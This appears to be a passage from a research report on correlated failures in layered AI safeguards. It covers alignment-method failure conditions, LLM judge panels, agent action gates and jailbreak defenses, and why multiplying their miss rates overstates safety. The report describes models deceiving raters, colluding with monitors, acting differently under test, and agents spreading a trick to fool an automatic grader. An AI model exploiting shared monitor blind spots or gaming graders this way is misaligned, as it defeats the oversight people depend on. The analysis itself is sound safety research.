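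One of their results does not depend on the simulation's settings. They count the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of them read the same data source, that number is one. Adding a sixth reviewer cannot raise it while three approvals are still enough, because the three who share a source can still approve the action on their own. To raise it, the plant would have to require more approvals or give some reviewers other evidence.

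Shared evidence also makes the failure harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when AI agents fail for the same reason, their agreement looks like confirmation. In the simulation, the reviewers disagreed 26% of the time when they shared a source and 91% when they did not. A manager who investigates split votes would therefore find far more of the errors if the reviewers used separate sources.

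### Conditions that defeat several alignment methods

Alignment methods aim to make an AI system behave as people intend, so they act earlier than a monitor that checks individual actions. They may still depend on the same assumptions. Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions in which a method might fail:

- *cost*: developers cannot or will not accept what the method costs, for example in lost performance;
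- *capability*: AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps;
- *deception*: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- *collusion*: AI systems cooperate against the people or systems overseeing them;
- *emergent misalignment*: training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general;
- *evaluation*: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
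- *generalization*: good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

Dung and Mai used each method's design and the existing literature to assess whether each condition gave the method a real chance of failing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, so the method fails when the answers become too difficult for people to judge. Collusion is not a problem for this method because no other AI system gives the ratings. Dung and Mai ran no experiments and assigned no probabilities, and they call the analysis exploratory.

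| Method | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
| AI feedback | Another AI model gives the ratings, using written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
| Weak-to-strong training | A stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
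| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | Deception, generalization |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
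| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, generalization |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three methods easiest to add to current models, but they share five failure conditions. Using all three would give little protection if one of those conditions arose. Debate and representation engineering share only one, generalization, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share none, even if the unclear cases count as failures. But Scientist AI would require a new way of building models, and the cost might deter companies from using it.

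Six of the seven methods may fail if good behaviour does not generalize safely. If that condition had a 1% chance of arising and always defeated all six, any combination of them would have at least a 1% chance of all failing together. The actual minimum cannbe calculated from the table, because it has no estimates of how likely each condition is or how often a method fails under that condition.

Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Dung and Mai write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists neither as a failure mode of the method. If the text is right, iterated amplification and representation engineering share deception as a failure mode, as well as generalization, and are less different than the table suggests.

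### When the cause is an adversary

An intelligent adversary, such as a human attacker or a misaligned model, could deliberately create several of these conditions, which the comparison treats as circumstances that may or may not arise. For example, a model might hide its aims from human raters and also persuade a monitor to cooperate with it. Two methods with no weakness in common could then fail together, even if nothing connects their failures in ordinary use.

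Safeguards that miss independently on ordinary events can still be weak against someone who searches for a way past them, which is a serious objection to using such a table to estimate risk. If two safeguards each miss 1 action in 100 independently, both miss 1 in 10,000. An attacker who could try 10,000 unrelated actions without being stopped would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past both. An attacker who learned from each attempt might need far fewer.

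The comparison is still useful for choosing methods. An adversary can defeat two methods that share a weakness by exploiting only that one, whereas exploiting two different weaknesses takes more skill and gives people more chances to notice. The table also partly accounts for adversaries, since deception and collusion are adversarial. It can identify combinations that are likely to fail together, but a lack of overlap is not evidence that a combination is safe against an adversary. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can also bias the measured miss rates of several safeguards at once.

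### Failures that spread between agents

All the coupling factors above can affect two safeguards that never communicate, whereas a cascade needs a channel between them. Vaid studied how far a cascade could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. On Vaid's instructions, one agent in each network cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem, not counting the instructed one, rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

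A shared tendency to cheat cannot explain most of this, because only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of the same size whose members saw an empty record. The effect depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid ran these networks on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was especially easy to influence. A single accepted cheat in the record raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96%, while the rate for a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rose from 17% to 58%. A shared base model can therefore make a cascade worse, because every agent is equally inclined to follow a bad example.

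Cascades have also occurred without a planted cheater. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 mathematical problems. After the agents had correctly solved 37, one discovered how to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

In such incidents it can be hard to tell how much of the behavior spread from one agent to another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that found messages about ways to cheat on a shared message board. They would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged behavior that had already begun. The same training could have given all of them that tendency, in which case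 part of the failure would have a common cause.

Running two safeguards separately on the same cases can reveal a common cause but not a cascade. Vaid's agents cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone and 94% after they had seen a cheat accepted, so testing them alone would have missed the higher rate.

Communication can also stop a cascade. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one teammate had cheated and nobody objected. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well after the automatic check had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

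## How often do AI safeguards miss the same cases?

Researchers measure how often safeguards fail together by giving several of them the same cases and recording which cases each one gets wrong. Most of this work has tested judges, which are language models that assess another model's answers or actions. Researchers often report the result as an effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the tested group's.

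### The effective number of votes

The formula is the same as for the copies of a forecasting model above, and it follows from the variance of an average. Suppose a panel has n judges, each judge's error indicator has variance v, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of phi. The sum of the indicators then has a variance of nv from the individual judges, plus n(n − 1) · phi · v from the covariances between them. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

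(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) · phi).

An average over m independent judges has a variance of v/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) · phi),

and this m is the effective number of votes. It equals n if phi is 0, and 1 if phi is 1. The formula also explains the ceiling of 1/phi: because phi is at most 1, the denominator is at least n · phi.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Phi averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs of judges, so the panel was worth

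9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

The same phi gives these values for panels of other sizes:

| Judges on the panel | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Each judge was wrong on 28–36% of items, and multiplying the nine rates gives a rate of about 4 in 100,000 for all nine being wrong together, or 0.04 items in the whole test. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Kohli calculates that if they had voted independently, only about 2 in 10,000 unanimous answers would have been wrong.

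Some of the 51 errors are debatable. Thirty-six were in the third of items that divided the human annotators most, and on 22 no answer was supported by half the annotators. But the judges also made the same mistakes on clear items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Using models from different companies hardly helped. Phi averaged 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the most accurate judge from each family was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step also reduced their worth, to 1.94 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 5.8 votes, but this comparison favours people because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them chose.

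*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with 21 judges, made by giving each of seven models three different prompts. The judges checked whether product descriptions supported statements about the products, such as their colour. Phi averaged 0.53 between judges on the same model and 0.34 between judges on different models. With an overall average of 0.36, the panel is worth about 2.6 independent votes, only 0.4 more than Kohli's panel of nine.

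This panel was still much more useful than Kohli's. Its majority verdict was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for its best single judge, whereas Kohli's panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points. An expert checked 100 of its unanimous verdicts and overturned none. The true error rate could be as high as about 3%, but that is well below Kohli's 9%. The difference may be because product descriptions leave less room for disagreement.

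The method may also have hidden some shared errors. In 89% of cases, the researchers accepted the original label as correct because the panel of judges agreed with it, and experts checked only a sample of these cases. If most of the judges made the same mistake as the program that wrote the label, the researchers would usually have counted that mistake as correct.

Newer and more accurate models shared even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the phi correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, phi was 0.60.

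Preference training does not seem to explain this on its own. Begin and colleagues found that it made copies of one model more alike, but when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models similar training, phi between the judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

Judges based on small open models were much less accurate than the leading models, but their errors were nearly uncorrelated with those of the leading models (phi = 0.07). Adding five such judges to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective number of votes, from 1.88 to 3.83. Yet the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. A panel can gain independent votes and still give worse verdicts if the new members are often wrong.

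The effective number of votes does not give the joint miss rate. Kohli's judges had an average error rate of about 0.32. If they had behaved like 2.18 independent judges, all of them would have been wrong on about 0.32 to the power 2.18, or 8%, of the items. They were all wrong on 5.1%. A risk budget needs the joint miss rate, so researchers have to count the cases that every safeguard misses.

### How many layers a stack is worth

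Yang counted shared misses for the gates on AI agents' actions described earlier, using 560 dangerous actions. The two judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, far more than the 1.1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. The set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplication.

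To compare such results, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the safeguards' miss rates, which for two safeguards is the square root of their product. If L independent safeguards each had a miss rate of g, their joint miss rate would be g to the power L. Solving for L gives

L = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052, so L is 1.32. The second judge added about a third of a layer. For the rules and one judge, g is 0.119 and the joint rate is 0.0125, so L is 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means the rules and the judge missed the same actions a little less often than independent safeguards would.

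The lowest possible L depends on how different the two miss rates are. If the worse safeguard misses everything that the better one misses, adding it catches nothing more, but L is still above 1 because g lies between the two miss rates. For the rules and the judge, this minimum is only 1.06. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions. Pairing the list with a judge would give an L of at least 1.83 even if the list caught nothing that the judge missed, so a value near 2 would be little evidence of independence.

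Across the six pairs of judges, L ranged from 1.21 to 1.57. When the rules were paired with each of the four judges, L ranged from 1.80 to 2.13. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as the Claude models did with one another, so using a different company's model again brought no clear benefit.

A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how much it added to a stack. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule-based gate's miss rate by about a fifth, but a stack of three judges and that gate stopped no more actions than before, because the judges had already caught the actions that the new rules covered. Multiplying the miss rates would have shown the risk falling by about a fifth. The crude pattern list, however, caught a few actions that three judges had all missed.

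### Cases that a safeguard refers to a human

A judge could also refer an action to a human reviewer. The GPT-5.5 judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other gate. Its miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of all, if referrals count as catches, but 9.8%, much like the others', if they count as misses. Yang reports results both ways because the study had no human reviewers, and finds that five conclusions depend on the choice. For example, the GPT-5.5 judge's errors appeared to have less in common with the other judges' only when referrals counted as catches.

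All five gates missed the same 2 of the 560 actions, or 1 in 280, whether referrals count as misses or catches. Multiplying the gates' individual miss rates gives about 1 in 26,000 if referrals count as misses and about 1 in 280,000 if they count as catches. These multiplied figures are too low by factors of about 90 and about 1,000, respectively. Two joint misses are too few to measure either factor precisely.

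A budget can avoid this choice by including the human explicitly. If h is the reviewer's miss rate on dangerous actions that this judge refers, the judge and the reviewer together miss

0.014 + 0.084 × h,

where 0.084 is the share of dangerous actions that the judge refers. With h at 1 in 100, the total is 1.5%. But a judge refers the actions it finds doubtful, and a reviewer may find them difficult too. If the reviewer missed half of them, the total would be 5.6%.

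### Results on unfamiliar actions

The rule-based gate's 13.4% miss rate is an average over three sets of dangerous actions. The gate missed about 6% of the actions in two sets that its developers had used to write or improve the rules, and 52.9% of the 87 in a third set, which covered areas such as cloud services and databases. A gate that misses half of all dangerous actions lets through about half of what the safeguard paired with it misses, even if the two fail independently.

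The third set also weakens the evidence for independence. On those 87 actions alone, the results were too uncertain to distinguish rule-and-judge pairs from pairs of judges. Combining the three sets may also have hidden some association between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, because most of the judges did better than usual on the set where the rules did worst. When Yang compared misses within each set, the odds ratios for the four rule-and-judge pairs rose to between 1.7 and 4.0, where 1 would mean independence, but none of these associations was statistically significant.

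Every gate missed most of the cases in another research team's collection of 558 risky code snippets. The misses of rule-and-judge pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence, and those of paired judges overlapped more. The near-perfect multiplication of miss rates in the main test therefore applies to one set of rules on one mixture of actions, and a developer could not assume it would hold for a new system.

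### Topics, inputs and whole stacks

Nobody was trying to defeat the gates in Yang's study. When an attacker can adapt to each safeguard, "missing the same case" can mean several things. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities:

- *shared vulnerable topics*: the attacker may word a harmful request differently for each safeguard, and the researchers record whether some version gets past each one;
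- *failure on one input*: both safeguards receive exactly the same wording, and the researchers record whether both let it through;
- *the leak rate of the stack*: the attacker works against all the safeguards together, and the researchers record how often a harmful answer comes out.

Multiplying two safeguards' failure rates is meant to estimate how often a single wording gets past both. How often both are vulnerable on the same topic can be a bad substitute for that figure. An attacker might have one wording that gets past a text filter and another that gets past a second AI model, but none that gets past both. The two safeguards would then share a vulnerable topic but still stop every attack when used together.

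Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three using 100 harmful requests and automated attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They tested seven safeguards, including text filters, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies requests and answers. Without protection, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut this to 3%, but the attack still succeeded 65–75% of the time against any one of the other six safeguards.

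For shared topics, phi was between 0.49 and 0.65 for the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model. When the researchers ran the same attack twice with no safeguards, phi between the two sets of results averaged 0.62, and no pair exceeded this by more than the measurement error. The results therefore do not show that the overlap came from anything the safeguards had in common.

Two safeguards tested on the same 800 attack prompts failed on exactly the same ones, giving a phi correlation of 1. The researchers had set both to block only 1% of ordinary requests, and at that setting neither blocked any of the attacks. The failures matched because both safeguards passed on the model's own answers. A developer who saw only the correlation might mistakenly conclude that two working safeguards had the same blind spot.

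The table compares the measured leak rate of the whole stack with two estimates of it. The first is the product of the safeguards' separate leak rates. The second is the share of requests that got past every safeguard when the attacker faced each one separately.

| Stack | Product of separate rates | Requests that got past each safeguard separately | Measured leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% |
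| All seven safeguards | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the individual leak rates gave a combined rate four times too low for the six safeguards and about five times too low for all seven. The seven together were not measurably better than the guard model alone, which leaked 3.0%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the remaining gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards. Chance variation between attack runs could explain much of it instead. Two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a phi of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on only about 67%. Counting the requests that got past six separate runs would therefore give too low a figure even if none of the safeguards had any effect.

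The evidence for interactions between safeguards is better on harmless requests. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60 of 100 such requests were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled stack refused 83. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or the wording of a request, which affects how the rest of the system responds. Interactions also matter for the parts of a budget that only add probabilities, because a sum of false alarm rates is a reliable upper limit only if each safeguard behaves in the stack as it did when tested alone.

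Each safeguard's separate miss rate also depends on the attacker. A second automated attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, even though it made about a thirtieth as many attempts per request and did worse against every other safeguard. A risk budget based on the first attack would have attributed most of its protection to the guard model's 3% miss rate, which was six times too low for the second attack.

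### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately built programs fail together. These differences alone may therefore explain some of the overlap in what AI safeguards miss, but estimates of how much vary widely.

| Study | How the researchers measured difficulty | What they tried to explain | Share due to difficulty |
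|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Errors of weaker models | Correlation between leading models | 0–10% |
| Kohli | Disagreement among people | The panel's shortfall in accuracy | 7–34% |
| Yang | Misses by the other gates | Joint misses beyond the product | 32–62% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Success of attacks without safeguards | Correlation between safeguards | 34–83% |

The studies explain different quantities, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They also measure difficulty in different ways, and a poor measure makes difficulty look unimportant. Kohli used disagreement among people, which correlated at only 0.30 with disagreement among the judges. Hossain and colleagues used weaker models, whose errors had almost nothing in common with those of the leading models, so the adjustment could hardly have removed much. In Yang's study, adding the rule-based gate to the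 measure of difficulty lowered one estimate from 54% to 32%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to what language models find hard.

The opposite error, mistaking a shared blind spot for difficulty, is also possible. Yang's highest estimates measure an action's difficulty by whether other language models miss it. If all these models learned the same mistake in training, the actions it affects would count as difficult. The difficulty function leaves the same ambiguity because it is always relative to one kind of program or model. For example, an action can be hard for language models but easy for a rule that looks for one particular command.

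In some tasks, the direction of models' errors can help explain why they fail on the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models made rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values, and the models tended to err in the same direction. If a question were merely hard, the estimates could fall on both sides of the truth, so a shared direction suggests that the models hold the same false belief or that the question misleads them all. Mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect, but removing the suspect questions changed the errors by only about 5%. This kind of evidence is not available for a monitor that can only approve or block an action.

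For a budget, the cause of the overlap makes no difference to the joint miss rate on the cases tested. Suppose 20% of the dangerous actions at the chemical plant are hard, and two monitors each miss half of the hard ones and 1 in 100 of the others, independently within each group. Each monitor then misses

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8%,

and both miss

0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.01² = 5.0%.

These figures are close to those for Yang's two Claude judges, even though the monitors in this example share nothing except the difficulty of the actions. A shared blind spot could produce the same figures, and the budget would be wrong by the same amount.

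The cause does matter when the plant's real actions differ from the test. If only 2% of them were hard, each monitor would miss 2.0% and both would miss 0.51%. The joint rate would be about a tenth of the earlier one, but 13 times the product of the individual rates instead of about 4 times. A developer who corrected the budget with the test's factor of about 4 would still underestimate the risk.

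The remedy also depends on the cause. Replacing one monitor with a model from another company could remove a blind spot that comes from one company's training, but it would do little about actions that are hard for all language models to judge. For those, the plant would need another kind of check or would have to prevent the agent from taking them.

### Safeguards that seldom fail

The safeguards in these studies failed far more often than a catastrophe budget would allow. Yang's gates typically missed 10–20% of dangerous actions, and most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards let through more than 65% of attacks. None of the tests was large enough to detect a joint failure rate of one in a million, the rate in the chemical plant's budget. The correlation may also change as misses become rarer.

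Even at ordinary miss rates, the samples were small. The close match between the rules and the judge in Yang's study depends on seven actions that both missed. With so few, the true joint miss rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 2.6%, which is about a third to nearly twice the product of their separate miss rates.

Better safeguards make this problem worse, because they leave fewer failures to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests on Llama 2, another older model, which refuses harmful requests more readily. The guard model let through about 1% of attacks, the rate assumed for each safeguard in the plant's budget. They ran the attack three times and compared the guard model's failures in each pair of runs. Phi was −0.01 in two of the comparisons and 0.70 in the third, so 100 requests were too few to show whether the guard model tended to miss the same requests from one run to the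 next.

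## How much does the budget overstate safety?

The chemical plant's three safeguards each miss 1 dangerous action in 100, so multiplying their miss rates gives a joint miss rate of one in a million. If some misses share a cause, the beta-factor model gives a higher rate. The overstatement factor is that higher rate divided by the budget's one in a million. The beta factors in the table are assumptions, and the last column applies if the agent proposes one dangerous action a year.

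| Assumed beta factor | Joint miss rate | Overstatement factor | Average time between disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 million years |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 10,000 years |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 | about 5,000 | 200 years |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 years |

Even a small beta factor greatly increases the risk. The risk rises a hundredfold when the shared fraction of misses goes from zero to one in a hundred, and only another hundredfold when it goes from there to all of them.

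The closest thing to a measured beta factor for AI is an estimate by Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They converted Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes into a beta factor of about 0.46, for reviewers that each miss 1 fault in 10. The same data fit any value from zero to 0.46, so 0.46 is an upper limit, not a best guess. Kohli's judges were also classifying pairs of sentences, not checking actions. If the upper limit applied to the plant, the budget would overstate safety by a factor of about 4,600.

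### Better safeguards and larger errors

Dividing the beta-factor formula for n safeguards by the product, pⁿ, shows what the factor depends on:

overstatement factor ≈ β / pⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − β)ⁿ.

The second term is never more than 1, so when the factor is large, β / pⁿ⁻¹ is a good approximation. With β at 0.1, the plant's factor is about 0.1 / 0.01², or 1,000. The miss rate is in the denominator, raised to a power that grows with the number of safeguards, so the factor rises when the safeguards improve and when the plant adds more of them. The table assumes a beta factor of 0.1 throughout.

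| Number of safeguards | Miss rate of each | Product | Joint miss rate | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 930 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |

Making all three safeguards ten times better lowers the true risk about tenfold, but the product of their failure rates falls a thousandfold, so the error in the budget grows by a factor of 100. Adding a fourth safeguard increases the error by the same factor but barely improves safety.

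With many layers, the error can be enormous even if each layer is unreliable. For Dung and Mai's ten alignment techniques, each failing one time in ten, multiplying the failure rates gives a one in ten billion chance that all ten fail. If we assume that 1% of each technique's failures have a cause that defeats all ten, they would all fail together one time in a thousand, ten million times as often as the multiplied figure implies.

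If n safeguards each have miss rate p, the factor cannot exceed 1 / pⁿ⁻¹, its value when they all miss the same attacks. This limit is low for safeguards that fail often, which helps explain why the factors measured for AI safeguards look modest. The two Claude judges in Yang's study missed the same actions 4.7 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent, but with miss rates of 10.5%, the factor could not have exceeded 9.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack of six safeguards leaked about four times as much as the product of the six miss rates, and the factor would have been under five even if all six had failed on the same attacks. Neither result suggests that the factor would stay small for safeguards good enough to meet a catastrophe budget.

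### Working backwards from the budget

Suppose the plant's owners would accept a true risk of up to ten times the budget, or 1 in 100,000. If each safeguard misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions, β must be below about 0.001. This means that of every 1,000 dangerous actions one safeguard misses, at most one could have a cause that also defeats the other two. A β this small is lower than any value on the IEC 61508 checklist for electronic safety systems.

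If the owners cannot reduce β, they have to improve the safeguards. When shared misses dominate, the joint miss rate is about βp, so each safeguard needs a miss rate of roughly the budget divided by β. The table gives the miss rate that each of three safeguards needs to meet the original budget of one in a million.

| Assumed beta factor | Miss rate each safeguard needs | Improvement on 1 in 100 |
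|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 5,000 times |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 10,000 times |

To meet the budget when β is 0.1, each safeguard has to be a thousand times less likely to fail than was assumed in the budget. The probability that all three fail is then only ten times lower than the probability that a given one fails.

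Both requirements take a lot of testing to check. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard misses no more than 1 dangerous action in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 test cases with no misses. Showing that β is below 0.001 takes just as many. The developer would need about 3,000 cases that one safeguard missed, none of which also got past the other two. If that safeguard misses 1 case in 100, it takes 300,000 cases to collect 3,000 misses.

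### Carrying a measured correlation down to rare events

Kohli's average phi of 0.39 comes from judges that were wrong about thirty times as often as the plant's safeguards are assumed to be. For two safeguards with the same miss rate, the exact equation for phi gives

overstatement factor = 1 + phi × (1 − p) / p.

If phi stayed at 0.39, the factor would be about 4.5 at a miss rate of 1 in 10, 40 at 1 in 100 and 390 at 1 in 1,000. But phi may change as misses become rarer, and two models that agree on common misses can disagree about rare ones.

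Suppose two monitors give each proposed action a suspicion score and block it if the score is above a threshold. The developer can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. In a shared-shock model, a common condition gives both monitors the same score on 39% of dangerous actions, and they score the other 61% independently. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes this way of producing a chosen correlation. If each monitor misses a fraction p of dangerous actions, the joint miss rate is 0.39p + 0.61p², and the correlation between their misses (phi) is exactly 0.39 at every threshold.

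In a Gaussian model, the two monitors' scores follow bell curves and are correlated across all dangerous actions. A low score from one monitor makes a low score from the other more likely, but the more extreme the first score is, the less likely the second is to be equally extreme. With a correlation of 0.68, phi is 0.39 when each monitor misses 1 action in 10, so the two models start from the same point. The table shows what happens as the developer lowers the threshold.

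| Miss rate of each monitor | Chance that the second misses if the first has: shared shock | The same chance: Gaussian | Overstatement factor: shared shock | Overstatement factor: Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 45% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 25% | 40 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 14% | 390 | 140 |

In the Gaussian model, phi falls from 0.39 to 0.24 and then to 0.14. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule. As misses become very rare, the joint miss rate falls roughly as p to the power 2 / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the scores. When r is 0.68, the power is about 1.2, compared with 2 for independent monitors and 1 for monitors that always miss together.

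The chance that the second monitor misses when the first does therefore shrinks towards zero, but the product shrinks faster, so the overstatement factor still grows without limit. Each tenfold reduction in the miss rate multiplies the factor by about six instead of ten. Furman and colleagues also prove that, for a given product of two miss rates, the joint miss rate in this model is highest when the two rates are equal. Two unequal monitors with the same product would therefore miss together no more often than the pair in the table.

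Which model is more accurate depends on why the monitors miss a dangerous action. If both read a log that leaves out the dangerous step, neither has any evidence of it, and lowering the threshold hardly helps until the monitors block nearly everything. A lower threshold is more useful when the action merely looks a little less unusual than most dangerous ones, because each monitor can then catch it at the new setting.

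Phi can also rise as safeguards improve. In the beta-factor model, a phi of 0.39 at a miss rate of 1 in 10 means that a shared cause defeats both monitors on about 4.2% of dangerous actions. If better training removed only the mistakes they make independently, each monitor would still miss that 4.2%, and phi would be 1. The shared-shock figures in the table are therefore not an upper limit.

### Evidence that could separate the models

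A developer could tell the shared-shock model from the Gaussian one by testing the monitors at several thresholds. Suppose the test includes 10,000 dangerous actions, and at one threshold each monitor misses 1 in 100. The first monitor would miss about 100 actions. The second would also miss about 40 of those under the shared-shock model, but about 25 under the Gaussian one, a difference that chance would seldom produce. This test would not work for a monitor that gives a verdict without a score, because it has no threshold to vary.

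*Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (2026) makes this comparison for cryptocurrency prices over 2,076 days. On days when Bitcoin was extreme, the chance that Ethereum was also extreme stayed near 65%, whether "extreme" meant one day in ten or one in a hundred. A Gaussian model with the same overall correlation predicted that it would fall from 57% to 40%. For Bitcoin and Tron, the observed chance stayed near 45%, while the Gaussian prediction fell from 33% to 15%.

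These figures come from currency prices, so they are not evidence of which model is right for AI monitors. They do show that data can distinguish between the models, but also that the data quickly become too sparse as events get rarer. The whole record contains only about 21 one-in-a-hundred days, far too few to check how the currencies behave on one-in-ten-thousand days.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, analysed the answers of 67 AI models to the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got 17 of the problems wrong, or 5.2%. A Gaussian model that Chen fitted to every pair of AI models predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%, and a simpler one with a single average correlation predicted 2.1%.

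The simpler Gaussian model was accurate for pairs of AI models but became less accurate as the group grew. A shared-shock model would explain this. If every AI model gets certain problems wrong, the rate at which all of them are wrong can't fall below the share of those problems, whereas the Gaussian prediction keeps falling as the group grows. Chen also tried the Clayton model, which keeps dependence strong among rare events, but it predicted a rate of only 2.6%. The Clayton model has no set of problems that every AI model gets wrong, so strong dependence between pairs was not enough to account for the result.

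Chen's evidence favours a shared component, but it depends on only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. If the answer key is wrong for a few problems, those would also appear to defeat every model. On 63 programming problems, the estimate from the Gaussian model with a single correlation was again too low, by a factor of about three, but only five of those problems defeated all 18 models tested.

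The test format also mattered: none of 79 science questions was missed by every AI model in multiple-choice form, but 10 were when the models had to write their own answers. A low joint error rate on one kind of test may therefore not carry over to another.

An analyst can easily misuse phi, the correlation between right-or-wrong results. A Gaussian model needs the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher. Across Chen's 67 models, the hidden-score correlation averaged 0.78 and phi averaged 0.53. Using phi instead lowers the model's prediction from 2.1% to 0.16%, about 1/32 of the observed rate. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

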